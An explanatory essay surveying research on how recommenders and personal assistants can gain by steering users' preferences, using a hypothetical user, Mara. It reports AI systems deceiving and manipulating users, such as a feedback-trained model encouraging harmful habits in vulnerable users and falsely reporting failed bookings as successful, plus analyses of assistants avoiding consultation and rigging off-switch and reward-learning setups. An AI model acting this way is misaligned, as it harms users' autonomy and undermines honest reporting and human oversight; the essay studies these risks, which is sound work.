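Suppose Mara clicks on half of the medical articles and half of the teaching articles her assistant suggests. For an event with probability q, the lowest average squared error a fixed prediction can achieve is q(1 − q), which here is 0.25. If she started clicking on 90% of medical articles and 10% of teaching articles, the error would fall to 0.09 for both topics, and the assistant could get 90 clicks per 100 suggestions by suggesting only medical articles. If she instead lost interest and clicked on 10% of everything, the error would also be 0.09, but the assistant would get only 10 clicks per 100 suggestions. Mara is equally predictable in both cases, so a system that maximises clicks benefits from her predictability only when it can predict that she will click.

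She could also become easier to satisfy. If she clicked on 90% of everything, the assistant could pick articles at random. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that training a recommender over a long horizon gives it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

Fybish and Susnjak note that firms with enough influence can steer people toward more profitable outcomes. These outcomes may not make people more predictable. For example, a company that sells exam-preparation courses earns money for as long as Mara keeps hoping to apply, even if nobody can predict whether she will.

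### Learning and steering

Prediction error is the easiest of these to analyse, because a system can reduce it in only two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them with an equation:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Here φ is the model in use today and θ is a candidate to replace it. D(φ) and D(θ) are the data that people generate under each model, and Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on the data D. PR(θ), the *performative risk* of θ, is its loss on the data that people generate after it is deployed. The term before the bracket is the loss of θ on today's data, and a developer who reduces it is learning. The bracket is how much the loss changes because people change. If it is negative, steering lowers the loss of θ.

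The equation holds for any model, since it only adds a quantity and subtracts it again. It is useful because changing the model can raise one part while lowering the other. In the earlier example, a share R(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p of users apply to medical school, and retraining settles at p = 0.5, with an error of 0.25. Suppose a replacement model treats everyone as certain to apply. On today's data it is wrong for half of them, so the term before the bracket is 0.5. After deployment its error falls to 0.2, so the bracket is −0.3. The replacement does much worse than the present model on today's data but better once it is deployed.

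The same calculation works for every p. People who apply add an error of (1 − p)² and people who don't add p², so the expected error after deployment is

R(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − R(p))p² = 0.20 + 0.20p − 0.20p².

This curve peaks exactly at the stable point and is lowest when p is 0 or 1.

The error is the sum of R(1 − R), which measures how unpredictable people are, and (p − R)², which measures how far the prediction p is from the true rate R. These terms are 0.25 and 0 at the stable point, and 0.16 and 0.04 at p = 1. Acting on a prediction of 1 makes the prediction wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the error, but it also makes people easier to predict, which subtracts 0.09.

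Retraining compares candidate models only on current data, so it never selects a model because it would make people more predictable. It can therefore produce a self-confirming model without any incentive to make people predictable. *Social Priors* (2026) suggests that a slower loop of this kind could run between generations of language models. In this loop, descriptions of how people use AI enter the training text, change how later models trust and cooperate with their users, and so affect the next round of descriptions.

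A system that minimises its error after deployment is pushed toward extreme predictions, though an extreme prediction can be harmless. At p = 0 the assistant changes nobody's decision, while at p = 1 it leads 60 more people in every 100 to apply. Both predictions have the same error, so a very small change in how many people would have applied unprompted can decide which one scores better. If that share were 21% and the slope stayed at 0.6, the error would be 0.21 at p = 0 and 0.19 at p = 1, and the best-scoring assistant would push everyone toward medicine. If the share were 19%, the best-scoring assistant would leave everyone alone.

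*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that retraining can converge to a stable point that has the highest loss of any model after deployment. For squared error and a straight-line response, retraining converges if the slope, which measures the strength of the influence, is between 0 and 1, but the error curve has a single lowest point inside the range only if the slope is below 0.5. The example's slope is 0.6, so retraining converges even though the error curve has no such lowest point.

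With a slope of 0.3 and the same baseline, retraining settles at about p = 0.29, but the error is lowest at p = 0.125, where about 24% of people apply. When the influence is this weak, minimising error after deployment would change fewer people than retraining does.

These results don't depend on using squared error. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied all strictly proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster without influence gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. Such rules include squared error and the logarithmic score that developers use to train language models on text. For every such rule, Oesterheld and colleagues found situations where only one prediction would come true but a different prediction scored better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring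 prediction is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range. For yes-or-no questions, they could design rules that keep it close to accurate, but these rules have to make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. For three or more outcomes, no rule achieves this. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation.

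A forecaster who reports only accurate predictions can still prefer some to others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, a newspaper's forecast affects the chance of a run, and a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate if published. The average squared error would be 0.09 at 10% or 90% but 0.24 at 60%, so the score is better for the two forecasts that leave less doubt about the outcome. It is the same for both, even though the bank is more likely to survive at 10%.

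The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models perform well on the distribution they induce. By that standard, an assistant that predicts its users will choose medicine can count as a success if it talks most of them into it.

### How much influence a firm has

A firm can gain from steering only if its choices move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this with *performative power*:

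P = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

In this formula, z(u) is a user's data as things stand, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, dist measures how far apart the two are, and E is the average over chance. If the outcome is whether someone applies to medical school, the distance can be 1 when the action changes the outcome and 0 when it doesn't. An assistant that starts at p = 0 and could switch to p = 1 then has a performative power of 0.6, assuming it discourages nobody from applying.

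Under standard smoothness conditions, steering adds at most a constant times the firm's performative power, P, to what the firm can gain by learning. A firm with no performative power can gain only by learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price.

They also report that, in a simple economic model, a firm's power, P, is highest under monopoly, increases with personalisation, and decreases when users have outside options. It drops to zero if two firms offer perfect substitutes. Mara's assistant personalises everything it does and has read two years of her email, so a rival that has never seen her email is a poor substitute. If the model applies here, a personal assistant with a long memory could have a lot of power over its user even in a market with many competitors.

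Researchers have estimated performative power for search engines. In online experiments that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite, consistently ranking the top result lower distorted its traffic by as much as 66%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a shopping-comparison site that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, 70% of them while it ranks among the top two results. Assuming the effect is somewhat smaller at the second position, Google could influence about 30% of the site's incoming traffic. A company can have this much power over clicks without having any influence over which career its users want.

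### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

A system that could improve its score by changing people might never do so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports early experiments on when systems do. It calls this kind of change *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm's own behaviour causes. The paper calls an incentive for some behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, and *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

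A news recommender could improve its accuracy by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. This incentive exists, but an algorithm can't detect it without data on how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's readership.

Krueger and colleagues built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner could do well either as intended or by changing its own future data. In the supervised learning test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if its guess for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number doesn't vary at the next step and is trivial to predict. A learner that guesses above 0.5 therefore makes a larger error now but has an easier task later.

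The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the present round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to count only the present reward, so an agent that behaves as intended should always defect. An agent that cooperates is giving up present reward to improve its future environment.

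Ordinary training algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed. The reward had not changed, and each learner still trained only on its present performance. But the copying step favoured learners with high scores, and some scored high because of what they had earlier done to their own environment.

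Failures were more common when copying was frequent. They occurred even when copying happened at every step, so the outer loop's longer time span cannot fully explain them. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also plays a part. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards. Control experiments supported both explanations. A different outer loop revealed the incentive only when its interval was longer than one step. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in 10 of 30 runs with no outer loop, though only from specially chosen starting conditions.

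The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers came back more often if they were interested in the top article, and seeing an article on a topic always increased their interest in that topic. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the recommenders only for predicting what readers would click on. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also made readers' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of readers change faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, it caused less.

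Krueger and colleagues programmed these readers to change, so the simulation cannot show that real readers would. It does show that a different training method can increase the drift even when the objective stays the same, and that a population can become more predictable because people leave. If undecided users gave up on Mara's assistant and committed ones stayed, its accuracy would improve even though it had changed nobody's aims.

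Russell's example of political extremes has some similar support. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) reports Evans and Kasirzadeh's finding that a simple Q-learning recommender learned to polarise simulated users. Their simulation assumed that seeing opposing views makes people more extreme.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment easier soon moves on and the next learner benefits, so the copying step no longer favours the learner that made the change. With context swapping, the learners behaved nearly normally in both unit tests, except that small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

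In the news simulation, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift, and it made learning harder for recommenders without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think swapping suits this setting badly because the simulated audiences diverge, so a policy that works well for one works poorly for another. Personal assistants would have an extreme version of this problem. Mara uses her assistant because it has adapted to her, and swapping would give her one that has adapted to somebody else.

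### Evidence from language models and live products

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether a language-model agent or a live recommender makes its users more predictable because doing so improves its score. The closest studies establish some parts of this mechanism.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), conversations with a model changed people's beliefs and choices about public policy and money more often than a comparison condition without AI did. It is less clear whether models can predict such changes. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured how people's beliefs shifted over 1,035 conversations with language models, some of which had hidden incentives. Leading models' predictions of these shifts correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently overestimated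 or underestimated them. With predictions this inaccurate, a system could still learn to steer people by trial and error over many users, but planning a change in one person would be hard.

For live products, the evidence is mostly indirect. A reply to the forum post points out that Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications. Such a system can take later effects into account, so it could in theory gain by changing its users. But the reply adds that the Facebook paper doesn't analyse its experiments in much detail, and that a method without planning might have worked too.

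Learning could also explain much of what companies observe. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, includes a model in which better recommendations increase viewing without changing anyone's tastes, by directing people away from a popular default and toward the title that suits them best.

### "Assistants are not trained to predict their users"

Russell was writing about systems that predict clicks, whereas developers train chat assistants mainly to complete tasks and write replies that people rate highly. If Mara's assistant learns only from her ratings, its training gives it no direct incentive to make her predictable. This objection holds for many current assistants, but researchers have begun to build assistants that rely on predicting their users.

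In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) argue that a proactive assistant has to anticipate what its user will do next. They trained a model, LongNAP, on about 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people. LongNAP takes a person's last 16 actions, retrieves relevant notes it has made about their past, and predicts the next eight. To compute the reward, they wait to see what the person does, and another language model scores how well the prediction matched, from 0 to 1. On average LongNAP scored 0.38, against 0.27 for the best alternative. About 17% of its predictions, and 26% of its most confident ones, reached 0.5, the level at which predicted and actual behaviour are broadly the same.

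Some people were much easier to predict than others. One participant, who used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys, scored 0.46, while the hardest person to predict scored 0.30. A system with this reward would score higher if more of its users behaved like the survey-taker.

LongNAP could not do that, because Shaikh and colleagues trained it on recordings from 2021. They have also released a version that trains continuously on a person's computer use, and a demonstration assistant, SleepWalk, that carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. If somebody combined the two and the record did not separate the user's actions from the assistant's, a prediction could come true because the assistant carried it out. Even then, the reward would cover only eight actions, or roughly two minutes of screen time, so it would create little direct incentive to change what Mara wants to do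 next year. But the agents in Krueger and colleagues' experiments also counted only the present reward, yet the copying step selected for longer-term effects.

Shaikh and colleagues themselves raise the related concern that people who habitually procrastinate may not want a model that helps them do it. The researchers see parallels with filter bubbles and with chatbots that flatter their users.

An assistant can also act on an inference without being trained on the user's next action. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, 2025) describes a system that can infer from messages with a friend that someone is preparing for a wedding. The system's assistant finds and carries out suggestions based on that inference. Without that training, any reward for steering the user would have to come from how the developer evaluates the product.

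### Product metrics and the choice between versions

Most commercial recommenders combine a prediction target with a business target. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which draws on practitioners' experience, reports that recommenders typically rank items by a score that reflects predicted engagement. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that developers train these systems to predict clicks and views accurately, assuming that behaviour shows what people want, even though clicks disproportionately reflect quick reactions.

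A company may train models to predict past clicks, but if it then keeps whichever one produces the most engagement, it is scoring them on what happens after deployment. *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* makes the general point that an agent whose reward depends on what users do benefits from steering them. If the company behind Mara's assistant tracks the share of suggestions that users accept, that share will rise if the suggestions improve or if users become more willing to accept them.

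Choosing between product versions can work like the copying step in population-based training. Suppose the company divides its users at random and tests versions of the assistant that act on 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. By the earlier formula, their errors after deployment are 0.248, 0.250 and 0.248, so the version at the stable point, 0.5, has the highest error. If the company keeps 0.6 and next tests it against 0.5 and 0.7, the errors are 0.248, 0.250 and 0.242, so 0.7 has the lowest. Further rounds of testing lead to 1, whereas retraining from any of these values would lead back to 0.5. The engineers can select versions that change people without knowing it, because they compare only error rates.

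The first difference is only 0.002, so the forum author's point about noise is relevant. With about 10,000 users in the group at 0.6, the difference would be roughly twice its standard error. A company with millions of users could detect it easily, while a start-up with 500 users would mostly be choosing at random.

Computing costs might add to the incentive to make people more predictable, although this is conjecture. Predictable users are probably cheaper to serve, because an assistant can prepare drafts in advance, ask fewer questions and send routine requests to a smaller model. If a company counts these costs when it compares versions of the assistant, a version whose users have settled into regular habits will look better.

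Tests of memory could have a similar effect. Suppose a developer measures how well the assistant remembers people's goals by asking users each month whether the goal on file is still right. A version of the assistant that opens every week with a summary of Mara's progress toward medical school may make her more likely to say in December that medicine is still her goal, and the developer would record this as better recall. In a test on fixed transcripts, only better memory could improve the result, because the people in them cannot react to the assistant.

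## What happens when the plan itself is the objective

The incentives described so far come from scoring an assistant on its predictions, or on what its users click and accept. The developers of Mara's assistant could drop those scores, have the assistant infer her plan once and ask her to approve it, and from then on reward only progress toward that plan. Her predictability would no longer affect the score. But Mara still has to carry out the plan, and she may change her mind about it, so an assistant that can affect her mind can still affect its score.

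Assistants that adapt to one person already tend in this direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that they target the preferences they have currently inferred and don't allow for later changes in the user or in society.

### A model of people whose preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what follows when preferences can change and the system can change them. Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which a system moves between states by choosing actions and collects points from one fixed reward function. Their *dynamic-reward* version has five parts:

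- S is the set of possible states of the outside world, such as which course Mara is taking.
- Θ is the set of the person's possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state, θ, covers anything in her that affects how she judges events, including preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, one of which is to do nothing.
- T gives the probability of each next world state and cognitive state, given the present ones and the system's action.
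- R_θ is the reward function of a person in cognitive state θ.

A person in one cognitive state can rate events that happen while she is in another. At 24, Mara can rate a year of teaching at 31, but she may rate it quite differently when she is 31. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* when no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by every reward function the person could come to have. In such cases, someone has to decide which of the person's ratings count.

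To define influence, they compare each policy with an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing. This formalizes the no-system baseline. A policy influences Mara if it changes the probabilities of the cognitive states she passes through over time. Keeping her as she is therefore counts as influence if she would otherwise have changed. Side effects count too, even if the system has no representation of her preferences. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

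The definition's main weakness is its baseline, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. In their news feed example, they treat serving ordinary news as inaction and call that choice somewhat arbitrary. Inaction is easy to define when an assistant could book something and doesn't, but less clear when Mara asks it whether she should become a doctor.

### Scoring everything by the original plan

The approved plan corresponds to what Carroll and colleagues call the *initial-reward* objective. The system maximises the expected value of

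R_θ₀(step 1) + R_θ₀(step 2) + … + R_θ₀(step H),

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start and H is the optimisation horizon. The appeal is that her later preferences don't appear in the sum, so the system seems to have no reason to touch them.

Suppose the plan gives 10 points for each year Mara spends in medicine and none for teaching, over ten years. Left alone, she would change her mind after year three and leave to teach, for a total of 30 points. If she stayed for all ten years, the total would be 100. Preventing the change is therefore worth up to 70 points. An action that makes the change 10 percentage points less likely is worth 7 points, and a very small action could be enough. For example, the assistant might leave a teacher-training open day out of her calendar, or answer her doubts with a paragraph about how common doubts are in the third year.

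This is *lock-in*, which means keeping a person at an earlier set of preferences because those preferences define the system's objective. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. His ratings depend on which Bob is giving them:

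| Who is rating | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If Bob starts in his natural state, the initial-reward objective works well, and the best policy is to leave him alone. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he somehow lost interest, the system would pull him back in, even though he would by then rate that at −100.

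Asking Bob again every year would not necessarily help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will confirm that he likes conspiracy theories. An annual review of Mara's plan has the same weakness if the assistant has spent the year keeping the answer from changing.

Lock-in can also hurt someone whose deeper aims never change. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. Perhaps Mara wants to help people understand their own bodies, and at 24 she thinks medicine is the way to do it. If she later finds that teaching suits that aim better, she has corrected a mistake about means, but the assistant's score still falls by 10 points a year.

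### Derek, who would hate being a poet

An objective that uses only a person's initial preferences can even push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though poetry wouldn't make him happy. He never pursues it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he dislikes it.

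The best policy by Derek's original preferences is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him forever. He then rates each step of his life at −10, but none of those ratings count toward the score. Carroll and colleagues note that one can construct cases where the person ends up arbitrarily unhappy this way.

Mara could end up in Derek's position. The plan she approved at 24 gives 10 points for every year in medicine, including years when she dreads going to work. An assistant with this objective scores as well if she wants to leave but can't as it does if she wants to stay. She might be unable to leave, say, because it helped her arrange a large loan that she can repay only on a doctor's salary.

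### Scoring by preferences as they change

The developers might respond by letting the plan move with her. Every January the assistant infers afresh what Mara wants, and each year counts by the plan in force at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective:

R_θ₁(step 1) + R_θ₂(step 2) + … + R_θ_H(step H),

where each θ is the person's cognitive state at that step. They argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come close to it, because a click records what the user wants at that moment.

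With the plan as the objective, Derek's misery as a poet now counts, so the best policy leaves him alone. But for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time and 100 every time after that, because he has come to like them. Over two steps this totals 0, against 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it totals 100 against 30, and over ten steps 800 against 100.

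Suppose the assistant scores points for each year in which Mara meets the milestones of her current plan: 10 if the plan is medicine and 8 if it is hospital administration. Medicine is hard to get into, so she would meet its milestones in only 30% of years, compared with 90% for administration. The expected scores are 3 and 7.2 points a year, or 30 and 72 over a decade. Mara has never mentioned administration, but if the assistant can get her to want it, the assistant gains up to 42 points, and each January it will have a record of helping her do what she currently wants. She also becomes easier to predict, though this objective doesn't reward that.

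One defense of the assistant is that, if the points are right, Mara gets more of what she wants in nearly every year, and plenty of people are glad they gave up a difficult ambition. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the points only makes sense if different versions of a person award them on the same scale. They give an example where that assumption produces an odd result. A person originally rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, she rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer that the system do nothing. Over ten steps, though, doing nothing totals 50, while influencing her nine times and then stopping totals 185. The highest-scoring policy goes against the preference of both versions because the influenced one rates both options higher.

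Nor can a developer read off from the numbers which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues give Bob's exact ratings to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa while her AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. When tired, she hates being nudged. Once energised, she wants the nudges, even for the times when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the news feed to leave Bob alone, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so no general formula over these ratings can give both answers. (Which of a person's successive selves has moral authority is a question about autonomy.)

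### How far ahead the system counts

In practice, the assistant would have to spend time persuading Mara to move to administration. Say this takes two years, during which she scores nothing. Over a three-year horizon, the move earns 7.2 points against 9 for staying in medicine, so the best policy is to leave her there. Over four years, it earns 14.4 against 12, so the best policy is to move her.

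Carroll and colleagues proved a general theorem along these lines for the real-time objective. It covers a deterministic setting in which a person has two possible sets of preferences, can move from the old set to the new one only if the system takes a particular action, and can never go back. Suppose the system can earn a higher long-run average score after the switch, judged by the new preferences, than it could ever earn without the switch, judged by the old ones. Then every optimal policy makes the switch if the horizon is long enough. Any loss from changing the person occurs once, while the gain recurs at every later step and eventually exceeds it.

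This suggests giving assistants short horizons, which helps somewhat. A system that counts only one week of results can't learn a manipulation that takes a year to work, because it gains nothing from later results. But some influence benefits the system immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes the user distrust the feed later, so a system that counts only the next click will choose it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In Derek's case too, encouraging the poetry is the system's best action even with a horizon of one step.

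A system with a longer horizon may take the later downsides of clickbait into account, but it may also gain from getting users addicted. No general rule says that a system gains from influencing people above some horizon and not below it. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, the system cannot influence the person with a horizon of one step. With two to five steps it can, but it loses by doing so. It gains with six to fifteen steps and loses again from sixteen onward.

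It can also be hard to tell how short a system's horizon is. Suppose that each evening Mara's assistant picks the suggestion it predicts will give her the best chance of being on plan at the end of the year. It never plans past tonight. But its predictions come from data on what happened to users in the months after each suggestion, while the assistant kept making new ones. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining on such a long-term measure amounts to policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. Under ideal conditions, the assistant ends up choosing as if it had planned the whole year. In practice, the predictions contain errors and the world changes between rounds of retraining, and nobody knows how much this weakens the effect.

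### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including the two above, looking for one that avoids these problems. They assumed that the system already knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change her, an advantage no developer has.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
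| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The aims she set out with | Locks her in, or makes her miserable in pursuit of an old ambition |
| Real-time reward | Hers at that moment | Her experience as she lives it | Rewards moving her to preferences that score higher |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to every step | Her judgment in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections, so converting Bob pays even in one step |
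| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Changes that would have happened anyway | Cannot aim for anything better than the baseline, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at that moment, but only policies that leave her preferences on their baseline course are allowed | Her preferences from any influence | Often permits little except doing nothing |
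| Myopic reward | Hers at that moment, one step at a time | Her from slow manipulation | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has judged correct | The preferences judged best | Somebody has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead her away from it |
| ParetoUD | All that she could come to have | Every version of her from ending up worse off than under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

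Carroll and colleagues propose their own objective, ParetoUD. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (the "UD") if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among such policies, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. In their example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Future cook Taylor and future teacher Taylor disagree about which career is better, but both think that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore push Taylor into either career.

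If Mara's case is like Taylor's, ParetoUD would let the assistant choose between medicine and teaching for her by something like a coin toss. That may be fine for someone suffering from indecision, but it seems a poor way to treat a 24-year-old who is still finding out what she likes. If instead one of her possible future selves would rather have stayed a technician than gone into medicine, the assistant could not push her toward medicine at all.

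Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must balance caution, which tends toward doing nothing, against difficult judgments about which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on their model, argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and that alignment is underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

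### Language models trained on their users' approval

Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of language models on people's ratings to the final-reward objective, because raters judge the whole reply in the frame of mind they are in after reading it. The comparison depends on several simplifying assumptions, but it suggests testing what happens when the ratings come from the users themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

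Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. They had it talk with users simulated by other language models, trained it on the conversations with especially good and especially bad ratings, and repeated the cycle. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In the setting closest to Mara's, simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for every user to enjoy the harmful choice. Still, the developers had asked only for good ratings, and the model learned to get them by changing what users did.

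In another setting, which resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A developer who checks average behaviour could therefore miss an assistant that steers only the few users who are most easily influenced.

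The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, although it improved the test results. Williams and colleagues also had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings but backfired in one, where a booking assistant had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter in place, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. If Mara's assistant failed to book her place at a teaching open day, the equivalent would be to ask whether she could really spare the Saturday.

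When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, and sometimes also included a plan to deceive the user.

All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the models were small even for 2024, though Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. They tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is little evidence for or against the long-horizon theorem.

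Studies of real people cover other parts of the process. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. The 2026 experiments on harmful manipulation showed that AI can influence people in conversations, but they did not test the effect of years of training on people's approval.

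### "An uncertain assistant would ask"

A well-known reply is that all these problems arise because the assistant is certain about Mara's plan. An assistant that knows it may have misread her plan has a reason to check with her and to let her stop it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives this reply a simple mathematical form. A robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the robot is uncertain about what the human wants, and the human is at least somewhat rational, the robot has a positive incentive to leave its off switch enabled, because it can learn from the human's decision.

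Suppose a block of ward shifts is worth 10 points if Mara wants medicine and −10 if she doesn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 55% chance that she does. Booking the shifts without asking is worth 5.5 − 4.5 = 1 point on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first and books only if she says yes, the average is 5.5 points if she always answers correctly and 3.5 if she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, asking beats booking exactly when the assistant is more likely to be wrong about what Mara wants than she is.

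Later work supports this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) worked out the robot's behavior for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that it depends on both. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) showed that a robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but when the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

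The reply is right about a lot, and following it would have stopped Mara's assistant from filling her calendar. But it works only if the assistant is as uncertain as the evidence warrants. By the earlier calculation, an assistant that counted as evidence her attendance at shifts it had booked would be 99% sure that medicine was her plan. Booking would then be worth 9.8 points and asking Mara, who errs 20% of the time, would be worth 7.9, so the assistant would stop asking.

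Careful bookkeeping would fix that, but a deeper difficulty would remain. The game has one round, and the human's wishes are settled before it starts. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves repeated interaction for later work. But over several years, an assistant can affect what Mara will say when it asks her.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses systems that learn what to maximise while already maximising it. Its main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 points of reward and medicine 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who maximises expected reward will ask the mother. The child is nominally learning which career to pursue, but has in effect chosen it by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong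 and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*.

They also trained simple agents on a small grid with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the agent had learned that they would. As long as it asked neither, it gave each career half weight, so it expected 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 points from walking straight to the money. Asking would have left it with less than 1 point. It therefore learned never to ask, even though its uncertainty was supposed to give it a reason to consult people.

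Mara's assistant could ask every question sincerely, obey every answer, and still steer her. Under the earlier scores, medicine earns 3 points a year and administration earns 7.2. With ten years to go, the assistant expects 30 points if it asks her today, because she will say medicine. If it first suggests a year in a hospital's administrative office, that year scores nothing but gives her an even chance of saying "administration" afterwards, so the assistant expects half of 9 × 7.2 plus half of 9 × 3, or 45.9 points. Mara can refuse the placement, and she can switch the assistant off at any time. The assistant gains by choosing when to ask and what to suggest beforehand. The year may teach her something true about herself, but the assistant would gain from suggesting it even if it didn't.

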